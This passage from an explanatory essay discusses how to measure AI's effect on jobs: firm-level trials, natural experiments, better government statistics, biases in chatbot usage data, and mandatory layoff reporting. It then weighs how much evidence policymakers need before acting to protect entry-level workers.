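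A trial with headcount as its outcome would have to randomise whole firms, for example by giving some of them a subsidy for AI software. It would need to be large. Suppose that firms' yearly headcount growth typically varies by 15 percentage points around the average, that the subsidy persuades a fifth of firms to adopt, and that AI cuts headcount by 5% at those firms. The average difference between the two groups is then only 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the trial needs about

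$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times 2 \times 15}{1}\right)^2 \approx 7{,}000$$

firms. That is expensive but not absurd for a government that already pays for business subsidies, and payroll records would supply the outcome at little cost.

Sudden outside changes in the price or availability of AI could serve the same purpose. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the data protection regulator. A month is long enough to see whether people work more slowly without it, but few firms would change their hiring over such a short interruption. ChatGPT's release was a lasting change, but it reached everybody at once, so researchers have to compare firms by how much they stood to use it. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens found that the firms that had spent most on online freelancers later adopted AI more heavily and cut their freelance spending. Each dollar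 less spent on freelancers was associated with about three cents more spent on AI. This is unusually direct evidence of AI replacing workers, but freelancers on these platforms are a tiny part of the workforce.

A study of more than 12,000 European and American firms, which Rinehart also describes, predicted each European firm's AI adoption from the adoption rates of comparable American firms. It found that AI raised productivity by 4% without reducing headcount. This method removes the influence of each firm's own circumstances, but not of factors that affect similar firms on both continents, so a worldwide boom in an industry quick to adopt AI could still be mistaken for an effect of AI.

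### What better official data would settle

Many American proposals concern government statistics. The most useful of Goldschlag's eleven recommendations may be to add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the Census Bureau tables that Tucker used to study young workers. The Bureau could take occupations from income tax forms, where people write in what they do, or from the states. Washington state already requires employers to report them.

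Data covering nearly all employers would show whether the gap in the Stanford payroll study is widespread or partly a feature of ADP's clients. It would not show whether AI caused the gap, because researchers would still be ranking occupations by exposure to AI. But larger data can help test other possible causes. Using the existing tables, Tucker estimated in *You're (not) Hired* that interest-rate surprises up to 2023 might explain as much as a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025. The surprises did not explain the sudden drop in hiring.

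Goldschlag would also add the National Directory of New Hires, a federal register to which employers must report each new worker within 20 days. The workforce tables appear about nine months late, but with the register officials could see a slump in junior hiring within weeks, nearly as soon as the Fed could hear of it from a recruiter.

He also wants AI questions in the monthly survey of job openings and turnover. A question about whether an employer uses AI would be enough to yield hiring and layoff rates for users and non-users, which are outcome measures. He is also open to an attribution question, subject to testing, about how many hires and layoffs were due to AI. In March 2026 a bipartisan group of senators asked the statistical agencies for something similar, including "how many hires, job postings, and layoffs are directly related" to a firm's use of AI. An employer might be able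 to count layoffs that way, but not the job adverts she never thought of placing.

The senators also wanted the turnover survey to record occupations. Goldschlag thinks the wage records are a better place for them, and the survey's small sample, which Beech puts at about 16,000 workplaces, supports his view. People who disagree about AI's effect on jobs readily agree on requests for better data. In an earlier letter, organised by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation in September 2025, economists urged the Labor Department to improve its measurement of that effect.

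Goldschlag's proposal that AI companies share data with the statistical agencies has more potential and needs more care. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) has already matched the dates when public companies bought OpenAI's business product to those companies' financial accounts, and found that larger companies were more likely to adopt it. Most employment studies lack such purchase dates.

Records of what people ask chatbots are a riskier basis for measuring exposure. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) runs the same employment analysis ten times, changing only the source of the usage data. The estimated effect varied by a factor of nearly two, and it changed sign when Anthropic's business data replaced its consumer data. Computer occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of American jobs, so a score built from those conversations partly measures which workers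 prefer Claude. When Yin and Ogut adjusted the usage data to match the workforce, the estimate from Anthropic's data shrank by 93% and the one from Microsoft's by 42%. The Stanford finding that young people's employment fell where users hand whole tasks to AI also relies on Anthropic's data, so it is worth repeating with other companies' records.

### Making employers report AI layoffs

Some legislators would rather require employers to report job losses caused by AI. In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about this on the notices that larger employers must file before mass layoffs. The form has a box for "technological innovation or automation", and a company that ticks it has to name the technology. Press reports in early 2026 said no company had ticked the box in almost a year, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among those that had filed notices.

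An empty box on an official form is weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs, since companies have reasons not to name it. But it is some evidence against the larger claims, because if AI were clearly the reason for many mass layoffs, at least a few companies would probably have ticked the box. Yet employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 cuts in press announcements in 2025, which suggests that companies give different reasons to different audiences.

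The notices would miss much of the effect even if every employer were candid. They leave out small employers, remote workers and independent contractors, as Beech notes, and states don't pass them on to the federal government. They also don't record hiring.

The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, goes further. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired and retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled. The Senate sent it to its labour committee, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Beech lists two other bipartisan bills on AI and employment data, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act.

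Counting unfilled posts would address the largest gap in the layoff figures. The reports would still rest on employers' judgement about cause, and a legal duty to report doesn't help a manager know what her firm would have done without AI. The duty might make the answers worse, because a company's lawyers would look for the narrowest defensible reading of "because of". A law that required facts would be easier to enforce and more useful. Employers could report which AI products they bought, when they bought them, and how many people they hired and lost in each occupation, and economists could estimate the effect.

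### Acting before the proof arrives

Better data will take years, and people disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Jed Kolko argues in his Brookings analysis that it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups of workers, and that lasting effects on the economy would probably take years to appear in the data. Till von Wachter, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) that the share of layoffs due to AI has been "notoriously hard to pin down".

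The harm from waiting for firm proof falls mostly on people at the start of their careers. Von Wachter's earlier research with Philip Oreopoulos and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned less than other graduates for about ten years. If AI is closing entry-level posts now, a government that waits will help people only after much of the damage is done. Proof also arrives late. Raymond and Dillon's results, published in November 2026, describe a product as it stood up to mid-2025. Beech adds that trade displaced millions of American workers over five decades while the country's data and policies failed to keep up, and she fears AI will do the same faster.

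Acting on misleading evidence can also do harm. If remote work or high interest rates caused most of the fall in junior hiring, a tax on AI would slow a useful technology without helping graduates. Money can also go to the wrong people. Yin and Ogut imagined a $10 billion retraining fund allocated by an exposure ranking based on chatbot conversations. About $3.9 billion would go to occupations that a ranking adjusted to the actual workforce did not identify as exposed.

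The usual test for a published finding, a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty, isn't designed for such decisions. Suppose a programme of trainee posts costs $1 billion, and it would prevent $4 billion in losses if AI is the cause of the slump and nothing otherwise. It is worth paying for if

$$p \times 4 > 1$$

where $p$ is the probability that AI is the cause, so anything above 25% is enough. An economist could put the probability at 40%, tell a journalist that nobody has proved the case, and still consistently support the programme. For a policy that costs as much as the harm it would prevent, she would need to be nearly certain.

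The amount of proof required therefore depends on the policy. Some policies hardly depend on the cause. People who have never had a job generally can't claim unemployment benefits, and a government could extend support to them whether AI, interest rates or remote work is to blame. Taxing AI or restricting its use makes sense only if AI is responsible, so it needs much stronger evidence. Rinehart recommends that Congress prepare for several futures at once, including one in which AI mostly helps workers and one in which it puts sharp pressure on entry-level jobs, and watch for early signs of each. Legislators could also agree now which measure of junior hiring to watch and how far it must fall before they spend money.
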